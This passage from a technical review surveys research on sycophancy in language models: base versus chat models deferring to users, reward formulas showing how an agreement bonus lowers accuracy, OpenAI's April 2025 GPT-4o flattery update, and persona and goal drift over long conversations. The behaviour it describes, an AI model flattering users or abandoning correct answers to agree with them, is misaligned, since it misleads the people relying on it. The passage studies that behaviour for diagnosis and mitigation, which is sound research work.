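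The prompts also differed slightly: Anthropic's version had the assistant begin its reply with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words moved davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%, far too little to explain the disagreement. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's models without RLHF had already learned to imitate a helpful assistant through a different kind of training, but Perez replied that they had not.

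The remaining possible explanation was the training data. Perez and colleagues had noted that pretraining text includes discussions between people with similar views, on sites such as Reddit. In the mixture formula, this is author inference, because the person who replies to Alice on a forum for her field probably shares her opinions. On other sites people mostly argue, so two companies with different collections of text could produce base models that behave differently. This explanation fits both results, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

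Later studies also disagreed, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in large base versions of Google's PaLM, and instruction tuning increased it. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, while Gupta and colleagues (2026) concluded that base models barely give way.

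### Opinions before the answer and objections after it

Yao and colleagues think these studies conflict partly because most of them count changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on the lead, which is the model's log-odds for its own answer over the one the user names, and the push, which is how much the user's opinion reduces that lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 for A over B, and "I think the answer is B" reduces it by 1.5, the model switches to B. A chat model with a lead of 6 and a push of 3 keeps A, although the opinion moved it twice as far.

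To measure the two separately, they tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five families that each started with a base model. They asked each version multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence naming one option, and recorded the probabilities of the answer letters. The sentence was attributed to the user, a professor, a stranger, or a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time".

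Every base model already deferred to such claims, and gave more weight to a professor than to the unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between kinds of claim and tested them on four question sets. Each base model and its released descendant ranked the claims the same way in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the effect did not depend on trust, since simply mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") produced between half and all of the professor's effect. In base models, a professor's claim or the user's own opinion added only about 1 in log-odds beyond that. The ranking also did not purely follow reliability, since a user who insisted on an option moved the models more than a professor who specialised in the subject.

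Post-training increased the median lead by a factor of roughly 2 to 20, although accuracy mostly rose by only a few points. It also raised the extra push from the professor and the user to between 2 and 4 in the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, but hardly changed it in the Llama 3.1 models. Chat models therefore switched answers less often than their base models without discounting the user's opinion. Counting changed answers would make them look more resistant to influence, when they were only more confident in their answers. The larger leads make a model as unlikely to accept a user's correction as to adopt a user's mistake.

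The pattern reversed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues replied to the models' answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers neither a reason nor another answer. They sorted each model's correct answers into fifths by the size of the lead. The three base models they could measure abandoned at most 20% of their answers in nearly every fifth, and almost none in the fifth with the largest leads. The released chat models abandoned more than half of their answers in the fifth with the smallest leads, and between 6% and 52% in the fifth with the largest.

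Naming an alternative had a larger effect. The post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly when it came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 dropped every one of its firmest answers after each stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance, because an expert weighing evidence would keep the firm answers and reconsider the less firm ones. Qwen2.5's chat model came closest to the expert, dropping nearly all its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

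The study separates two behaviours that earlier work often treated as one. Deference to an opinion in the question comes from pretraining, while most of the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects comes from post-training. The chat template does not explain either behaviour, since adding it to the base models and removing it from the chat models neither created nor removed them. Yao and colleagues looked only at single-letter answers and a single reply, so a model that reasons before answering might behave differently.

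### How a reward for agreement changes accuracy

The reweighting formula shows what happens if raters like being agreed with. A reward of 1 for a right answer adds β to the log-odds. Suppose that raters also give *b* points to any answer that matches the user's opinion, and that the question has only two possible answers. Then

- user right: tuned log-odds = starting log-odds + β(1 + b)
- user wrong: tuned log-odds = starting log-odds + β(1 − b).

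The gain from tuning now depends on the prompt, even though the reward function is the same for every prompt. The table assumes a starting accuracy of 0.55, β = 3, and a base model that ignores the user's opinion.

| Agreement bonus *b* | User right | No opinion stated | User wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

With a bonus of 1.2, a user with a mistaken belief gets worse answers than the base model would give. The middle column is the same in every row, so an ordinary benchmark, whose questions contain no opinions, cannot detect the bonus.

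The effect of further training also depends on the size of the bonus. If further training raises β from 3 to 10, accuracy for the mistaken user rises to 0.99 with a bonus of 0.5 and falls to 0.14 with a bonus of 1.2. A bonus of exactly 1 cancels the reward for being right, so accuracy for that user stays at 0.55 whatever β is.

If the base model already defers to the user, tuning for correctness alone leaves that deference in place. Suppose a wrong opinion from the user lowers the base model's log-odds of a correct answer by 1, about the size of the effect Yao and colleagues measured beyond that of a bare mention. The base model's accuracy is then 0.31. Tuning with β = 3 and no bonus for agreement raises this to 0.90, compared with 0.96 when the user states no opinion. The Llama 3.1 models fit this case, since their push toward the user's opinion barely changed. In the other three model lines,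 the push rose by about 1 to 3, which at β = 3 would take a bonus between a third of a point and one point. These estimates are rough because those models also went through instruction tuning, which the formula leaves out.

The drop in accuracy also depends on how accurate the base model was. If the base model gets a question right 99% of the time, a bonus of 1.2 lowers that only to 98% when the user is wrong. Accuracy falls most on questions where the model was already unsure, and users are also most likely to be wrong about those questions.

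### Whether raters and reward models favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the best-known evidence that agreeing with the user is rewarded. They found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful. They concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

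*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives when optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by the average of e^(β·r) over the base model's agreeing answers, divided by the same average over its correcting answers, where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, this ratio exceeds 1 if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-rewarded answers, which can reverse the result.

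For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a charming one, scores 2. Agreeing answers then have an average reward of 0.2, compared with 1 for correcting answers. Tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.6 at β = 1, but by 2 at β = 3. A developer who checked only the average rewards would wrongly expect more training to reduce sycophancy.

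Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers to raters' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create this gap, which depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine such pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is then slightly negative, so the reward model learns to favour correction. Raters may therefore prefer agreement in most cases without producing a sycophantic model, provided that they strongly reject it in the worst cases.

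They also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares the prompt's misconceptions.

Their experiments measured how far public reward models favour agreeing with the user. For each question with a mistaken belief attached, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more samples made the selected answers more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A version of the model tuned with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the instruction-tuned one. Because the experiments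 started from an instruction-tuned model, they show the effect of adding the reward but not how a raw base model behaves.

The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief, just large enough to stop tuning from increasing agreement. In the example with a bonus of 1.2, a penalty of 0.2 raises accuracy for the mistaken user from 0.40 back to the base model's 0.55. Removing the whole bonus would raise it to 0.96, so a penalty that only prevents amplification gives up most of the accuracy that the reward for correctness could have gained. Either penalty also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, which is difficult when users imply their beliefs without stating them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar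 score.

### Which stage adds the sycophancy

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute the usual emphasis on human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at every major stage of training. For one of these, the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, the table gives the percentage of answers that sided with the user, as judged by another language model. Chance is 50%.

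| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

On all three tests, instruction-tuned models scored at least 92% of what they scored after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role.

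Percentages understate the effect of the later stages. In log-odds, instruction tuning and preference training contributed about equally to the increase in Tülu 3, adding 0.77 and 0.72. In OLMo 3, the largest increase by far, 1.16, came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rewarding correct answers does not reward siding with users on philosophy, so the formula does not explain this result. In SmolLM3, most of the increase came before instruction tuning, in an intermediate stage that continues pretraining on a smaller, better selection of text.

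The base models scored 71% to 72%, well above the near-chance figures for OpenAI's older base models. The tests differ, since Yang and colleagues included politics and philosophy, judged written answers and discarded any that took no clear side. The newer models' pretraining text may also include many chatbot conversations in which the assistant agrees with the user, but this is a guess.

Their second test challenged models with rebuttals to correct answers on mathematics and medical questions. The base models looked worst, abandoning 59% to 78% of their correct answers, compared with 43% to 68% for the final versions. Yao and colleagues' base models mostly kept their answers, but the two results may not conflict, because the rebuttals in this test grew steadily stronger, ending with justifications and citations, whereas a bare objection contains no argument. A base model that solves a mathematics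 problem only some of the time will also often get it wrong on a second attempt, with or without pressure, and the test counts that as giving way.

The third test measured social sycophancy, such as offering emotional validation, avoiding direct advice and accepting the user's framing. Scores rose from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84% after instruction tuning and changed little afterwards. Instruction tuning sharply increased validation and indirectness, but the base models already often accepted the user's framing. These behaviours are matters of manner and judgement, so the results show that post-training gives the assistant an agreeable character, but not that the assistant gets facts wrong.

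Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They extracted a sycophancy direction from each model's activations, much like a persona vector, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. Average activation was similar for instruction-tuning and preference data, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for instruction tuning. Datasets about personas, with named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", tended to score highest, so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Pushing activations along the direction roughly doubled sycophancy in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but had little effect in OLMo 3.

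Two of their observations mean that human preferences could still be a cause. In all three families, the answers that raters or judges preferred activated the direction more than the rejected ones did. Other companies' chat models, which had been through preference training, also wrote much of the instruction-tuning data, so instruction tuning could be passing on sycophancy that RLHF had created in an earlier model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because the companies have not published how they trained those models.

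### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a change to the reward made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI released the updated model on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt to limit it. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

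The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and called the resulting answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

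The formula shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, users' ratings give 2 points for agreement, and the total is a weighted average of the two. With a weight of 0.2 on the ratings, a base accuracy of 0.55 and β = 3, the tuned model is right 80% of the time for a user who states a mistaken belief. Raising the weight to 0.4 lowers this to 40%, but for users who state no opinion, accuracy only falls from 93% to 88%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

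The model had mostly done well on standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the other results were good. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and treat personality problems as reasons to block a release. OpenAI's account covers flattery and emotional support and includes no figures for factual accuracy, but it shows that a deployed assistant's default persona can change within days. The company had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

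### What OpenAI's rules require

The update broke OpenAI's own rules in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Decoder reported that, under the February 2025 version, models were supposed to act like "a firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

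A written rule affects a model only through training and instructions. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lists compliance with the Model Spec as one of several things its reward signals measure, alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Whether a model follows the rule against sycophancy therefore depends on how much weight the rule gets relative to users' approval. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

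OpenAI has also kept revising the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update in October 2025 added examples in which the model responds to users with signs of delusion or mania by acknowledging their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a mistaken belief in a user's question.

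## Competence over long contexts

A chat model can answer a question correctly in a new conversation but get it wrong after a long exchange. Its persona may have shifted away from the assistant, it may have misread or forgotten the user's request, or it may be repeating an error from one of its earlier replies. Only a shift of persona bears directly on whether post-training gives a model one stable persona.

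### Evidence for and against the assistant

In the mixture formula, post-training puts most of the weight on the assistant before a conversation begins. By Bayes' rule, each turn then changes the log odds of the assistant over any other author. The change is the logarithm of the turn's probability in a conversation with the assistant divided by its probability in a conversation with the other author. The log odds therefore rise when the turn is more likely with the assistant and fall when it is less likely.

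Suppose the assistant starts 6 units of log-odds ahead of a careless author, and each careless turn removes 0.2 from that lead. The two are equally likely after 30 turns. If the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of turns, so that N turns remove 0.2 × √N, this takes 900 turns. The table assumes that the assistant answers correctly 90% of the time and the careless author 40%, the same rates as the expert and novice in the earlier example.

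| Turns, steady evidence | Turns, square-root evidence | Assistant's lead | Assistant's weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 400 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 900 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

With steady evidence, accuracy falls by one point in the first 10 turns and by 38 points between turns 20 and 40, so the persona would appear stable in a ten-turn test.

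Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, proposed a formula of this kind for the log-odds that a model has adopted a new character after N examples of it in the context:

log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m.

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ sets how much the examples count, and α sets how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks. The last term covers activation steering, which adds a persona vector at strength m, and the coefficient a measures how strongly the model responds. The exponent 1−α comes from assuming that the n-th example adds evidence in proportion to 1/n^α, because earlier studies found that models learn less from each further example. Adding up N such terms gives roughly a multiple of N^(1−α).

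Without steering, the new character draws level with the old one at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

If the new character is the careless author, b is −6 and γ is 0.2. Then N* is 30 when α is 0 and 900 when α is 0.5.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They filled the context with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular kind of person, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. After they fitted a, b, γ and α, the formula's predictions for held-out conditions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B took on the characters after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. Greater ability may therefore make a model quicker to follow the evidence in its context rather than steadier.

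The researchers fitted averages over many contexts and tested only instruction-tuned models. Their examples were the assistant's own replies and were all consistent with one another. In ordinary use, careless turns usually come from the user, so each may remove far less than 0.2.

A model's own answers are more direct evidence. In the two-author example, the novice is six times as likely as the expert to give a wrong answer. Each wrong answer cuts the expert's lead by 1.8, and each right answer adds 0.8. If every answer counts in full, four wrong answers in a row erase a lead of 6. But an expert who is right nine times in ten gains about 0.55 per answer on average, so its lead grows as the conversation goes on. On this account, the persona is at risk mainly when something else causes the wrong answers, such as another model or a run of questions that are too hard.

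### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can change the conversation and see whether accuracy recovers. The table gives the result to expect from each cause acting alone.

| Change | Persona has shifted | Instructions misread or forgotten | Earlier error repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate every instruction in the last message | Still worse | Recovers | Still worse |
| Remove the model's earlier replies | Recovers if those replies caused the shift | Still worse | Recovers |
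| Ask an unrelated question with a known answer | Still worse | Normal | Normal |

Asking the model an unrelated question can distinguish a shifted persona from a repeated error, because the context contains no earlier attempt at that question for the model to copy. Removing the model's earlier replies from the context cannot distinguish these two explanations.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

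Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse 15 chat models do when a user explains a task gradually. They split each of 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. For example, a mathematics problem about how long it takes to make 60 snowballs became five messages, with the question first and the rate of melting last. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In separate conversations, the models received either the original instruction or a list of all its pieces in one message. The researchers ran every combination of model, instruction and format ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

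Performance was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the pieces came one at a time, but only 5% lower when they came together in a list. The table gives GPT-4.1's results. The first four rows are percentages of correct answers, and the last two are quality scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
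| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Stronger models lost as much accuracy as weaker ones, measured in log-odds. On mathematics, GPT-4.1 lost 1.52 and Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.09, falling from 63.9% to 37.4%. The test was also lenient, because models often had several attempts and a conversation ended as soon as they answered correctly.

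A gradual change of persona does not explain these results well. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the loss appeared with only two messages, and splitting the same instructions into as many as eight made little further difference. If the persona shifted as evidence accumulated, the loss would start small and grow with each message. Both models also translated a German document about equally well whether they received it whole or two sentences at a time, so the number of turns did no harm by itself. In that task, the models could translate each new pair of sentences without revising the rest.

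Laban and colleagues then added a final message that restated every requirement. On four tasks, GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. Forgotten or scattered requirements could account for part of that gain, but the final message also gave the model another attempt. Given the same list without the earlier conversation, GPT-4o scored 90.9%. Since the final message contained everything the model needed, the remaining gap of 14 points comes from the earlier conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the gap was 18 points.

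The researchers' explanation is that models offer complete answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on them. This fits the large differences they found between runs of the same instruction. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the best and worst tenths more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but a bad early guess spoiled many of the runs. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

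*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether twelve models could tell right suggestions from wrong ones during conversations about medical questions. On average, the models adopted between 30% and 40% of wrong suggestions, depending on the question set. On one set, GPT-5.2 adopted 4.2% of wrong suggestions and 93.1% of right ones, as a competent expert would. Qwen3 32B adopted 49.2% of wrong suggestions and 47.7% of right ones, so whether a suggestion was right had almost no effect on its decision to switch. Even GPT-5.2 adopted about a fifth of the wrong suggestions on the other two sets.

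### Errors the model copies from itself

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, reran the piecemeal mathematics problems with the models' earlier replies replaced by a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered. Where it did, the model had often invented a detail early in the full conversation, or made a flawed argument that led it to declare the problem impossible.

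The same researchers also tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations from public collections. Replacing the models' earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often worked as well as keeping the full text, or better, as judged by GPT-5. Deleting the entire history made answers much worse.

To estimate how often earlier replies caused errors in later ones, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 GPT-5.2 replies. It flagged 104 of them, or 14.3%. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a technique called UMAP and later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug.

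The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the 96 flagged answers in the three most common categories. All of the flagged errors disappeared, so length did not cause them. The control is weak evidence about other effects of length, because an error copied from an earlier reply would be very unlikely to recur once that reply was removed.

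In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologised for the filler and called it "unrelated garbage text" from its own earlier replies. It did not write more of it, whereas a base model continuing the document probably would have. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that bad text in the assistant's turns does not always make its later writing bad.

#### Wrong drafts

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put wrong draft solutions to a problem in the prompt and asked eleven reasoning models to check them and then solve the problem themselves. The drafts came from the strongest open-weight models on each task. They kept only questions that those models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so accuracy may fall less on ordinary questions. The table shows accuracy with no draft and with one wrong draft, on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition and 132 graduate-level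 science questions, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | Mathematics: no draft → wrong draft | Science: no draft → wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% → 90.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% → 81.7% | not tested |
| Nemotron 32B | 78.4% → 61.5% | 66.8% → 49.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% → 55.3% | 58.2% → 35.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% → 31.3% | 57.6% → 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% → 18.8% | 47.0% → 16.9% |

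GPT-5 and Gemini lost much less than the open-weight models, although 13 problems are too few to measure small losses precisely.

Two further results suggest that such losses come from copying the draft, although a change of persona could also produce them, since a wrong solution is evidence of a weak author. Cheng and colleagues used a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, because they could write each solution as a tree and count the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that the models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer in structure to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. A model playing a novice could make mistakes that don't resemble that particular draft. Accuracy also stayed well below its normal level on most tasks even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. A draft that the prompt rejects is weak evidence about the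 assistant's persona, but the model can still follow its reasoning.

The effects of copying earlier answers can build up over many rounds. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its previous answer, its accuracy gradually fell, while a majority vote among independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts. Training models to start afresh after judging a draft wrong helped, as did filtering or rewriting the drafts, but neither approach fully restored accuracy.

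### Taking over from a weaker model

If a model infers its own competence from the assistant's earlier turns, a strong model should do worse when a weak model wrote those turns. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models in every combination, with one model answering the early turns and another writing only the last answer. In the first of its two tests, the models answered ten questions in a row about a passage that stayed in the context, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how many words the last answer shared with a reference answer. When each model wrote the whole conversation, GPT-5-nano scored lowest, at 0.69, and the others scored between 0.72 and 0.79. The table shows how these scores changed when a different model wrote the early turns.

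| Model writing the last answer | After GPT-5-nano | After Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.000 | +0.007 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.002 | +0.032 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | −0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.045 | −0.025 |

GPT-5.2 did as well after the weakest model's answers as after its own. DeepSeek did worse after both other models' answers, even though one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek when each worked alone. If DeepSeek were inferring how well to answer from the quality of the earlier answers, Claude's would not have lowered its score, so their unfamiliar style is a likelier cause. Style also affects the measure itself, because a longer answer that is equally correct shares a smaller proportion of its words with the reference.

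The other test had three turns, each adding requirements that a program could check, such as a length limit. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose by 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the first two turns, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by nearly 8 points when GPT-5-nano did. These effects may come partly from how well the first model met the early requirements, which also affects the score. Khraishi and colleagues think models tend to continue whatever format they find in the conversation. Since GPT-5-nano's answers were only somewhat worse than the other models', neither test shows what would happen after a long run of plainly wrong answers.

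#### Inheriting a lost goal

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether models keep to a goal when they take over from a model that has drifted from it. The models managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urged them to favour firms with low emissions. GPT-4o mini gradually abandoned the profit goal, but the newer models kept to it for all 30 steps. The newer models then continued from GPT-4o mini's 30 steps for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Models that reasoned before acting did better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably followed the instructions.

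Some of the failures came from an ambiguous instruction. GPT-5-mini also fell short of the goal when the system prompt did not explicitly tell the agent to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. A clearer prompt fixed this. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares that GPT-4o mini had bought. These experiments measured whether models kept to a goal, not whether they answered correctly.

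Length alone does not seem to produce this drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested two replacements for the early part of a similar task. Agents drifted less after one long message that repeated a single token than after a version that kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences. The paper concludes that agents mainly continue patterns in the context. But the random sentences contain no earlier trades to imitate, so the comparison is better evidence against length as the cause than for any particular pattern.

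*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether 15 open-weight models could recover after researchers inserted misleading steps into their reasoning, and whether they could use another model's correct but unfinished reasoning to solve problems they could not solve alone. High scores on ordinary benchmarks did not explain success on either test.

### Personas over a hundred rounds

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tested how long assigned personas last. The study ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds with seven models and used those dialogues as context for standard tests. The models portrayed their personas less faithfully as the dialogues went on, especially when they also had a task to complete, and their answers became more like the same models' answers without a persona. At the start, the models had followed instructions better without a persona.

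The evidence account can explain why the models returned to the default. The user asks for a persona once, at the beginning, while every ordinary helpful reply afterwards is also evidence for the default assistant. But the models may just have stopped following an instruction from 100 rounds earlier. Repeating the instruction late in the dialogue would help separate these explanations, because a model that had only lost track of it should return to the persona at once.

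### Long coding sessions

In long programming sessions, models can move away from the default assistant. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three real sessions in *ContextEcho*, taken from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and running to thousands of turns. At chosen points they copied the conversation, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language was its favourite, and discarded the copy so that the question never affected the session itself. They asked 23 models from ten organisations the same questions, both after part of a real session and after filler of the same length.

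Another language model scored each answer from 0, a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, the manner of a typical assistant. In the longest session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.72 lower on average after the real conversation than after the filler. For example, it denied having a favourite language after the filler but chose Python after the real session. The gap was present at all twelve points in the session and persisted even though the software compressed the conversation six times to save space. Averaged over six models that drifted, scores changed by 0.09 on questions about the model's identity, such as its name, and by 0.63 on questions about its relationship with the user.

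These scores measure manner rather than competence, because choosing Python is not a mistake. Ding and colleagues also asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting. In a chat without tools, Anthropic's models broke this rule more often and wrote longer replies after the real session than after filler. When the models had tools, the drift could help them continue the work. The gap may also partly reflect a model matching a colleague's tone, since a coding session contains plenty of evidence about how its participants write and filler has none. A remark about the control suggests that each model saw only about 30,000 characters, much less than a session of thousands of turns.

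One user message that reasserted the assistant's role restored the model's usual manner in every model on which it was tried, and the effect did not fade measurably over the following turns. If thousands of turns had made another character much more likely than the assistant, one message should not have reversed that. The result fits better with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message.

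### Base and chat models at the same length

Laban, Huang, Cheng, Khraishi and their colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their results cannot show how much post-training protects competence over a long context. Yao and colleagues compared base and chat models, but only over a single user reply.

Post-training could make a model steadier by giving the assistant a larger starting lead over the careless author or by reducing the effect of each bad turn. Suppose the assistant starts with a log-odds lead of 1 in a base model prompted to act as an assistant and 6 in its chat version, and each bad turn reduces the lead by 0.2 in both. The assistant and the careless author would be level after 5 turns in the base model and after 30 in the chat model. At 10 turns, the assistant would have 27% of the weight in the base model and 98% in the chat model, so the chat model would seem immune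 to bad turns. By turn 40, the careless author would dominate in both. If post-training also halved the effect of each turn, the two would be level after 60 turns in the chat model. A comparison therefore needs several context lengths, because a result at one length can't show whether the chat model has a larger starting lead or is less affected by each turn.

The best context for such a test would be a series of answered questions on unrelated subjects, followed by a new question with a known answer. One version would have mostly right answers and the other many wrong ones, and both would have the same number of tokens. As in the test of careful and careless prompts, the chat model would get each version with and without its template. The model could answer the new question without earlier instructions and would have no earlier attempt to copy, so lower accuracy after the wrong answers would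 point to the persona as the cause. The version with many wrong answers should still include some right ones, because a model that sees only mistakes may infer that the user wants them.
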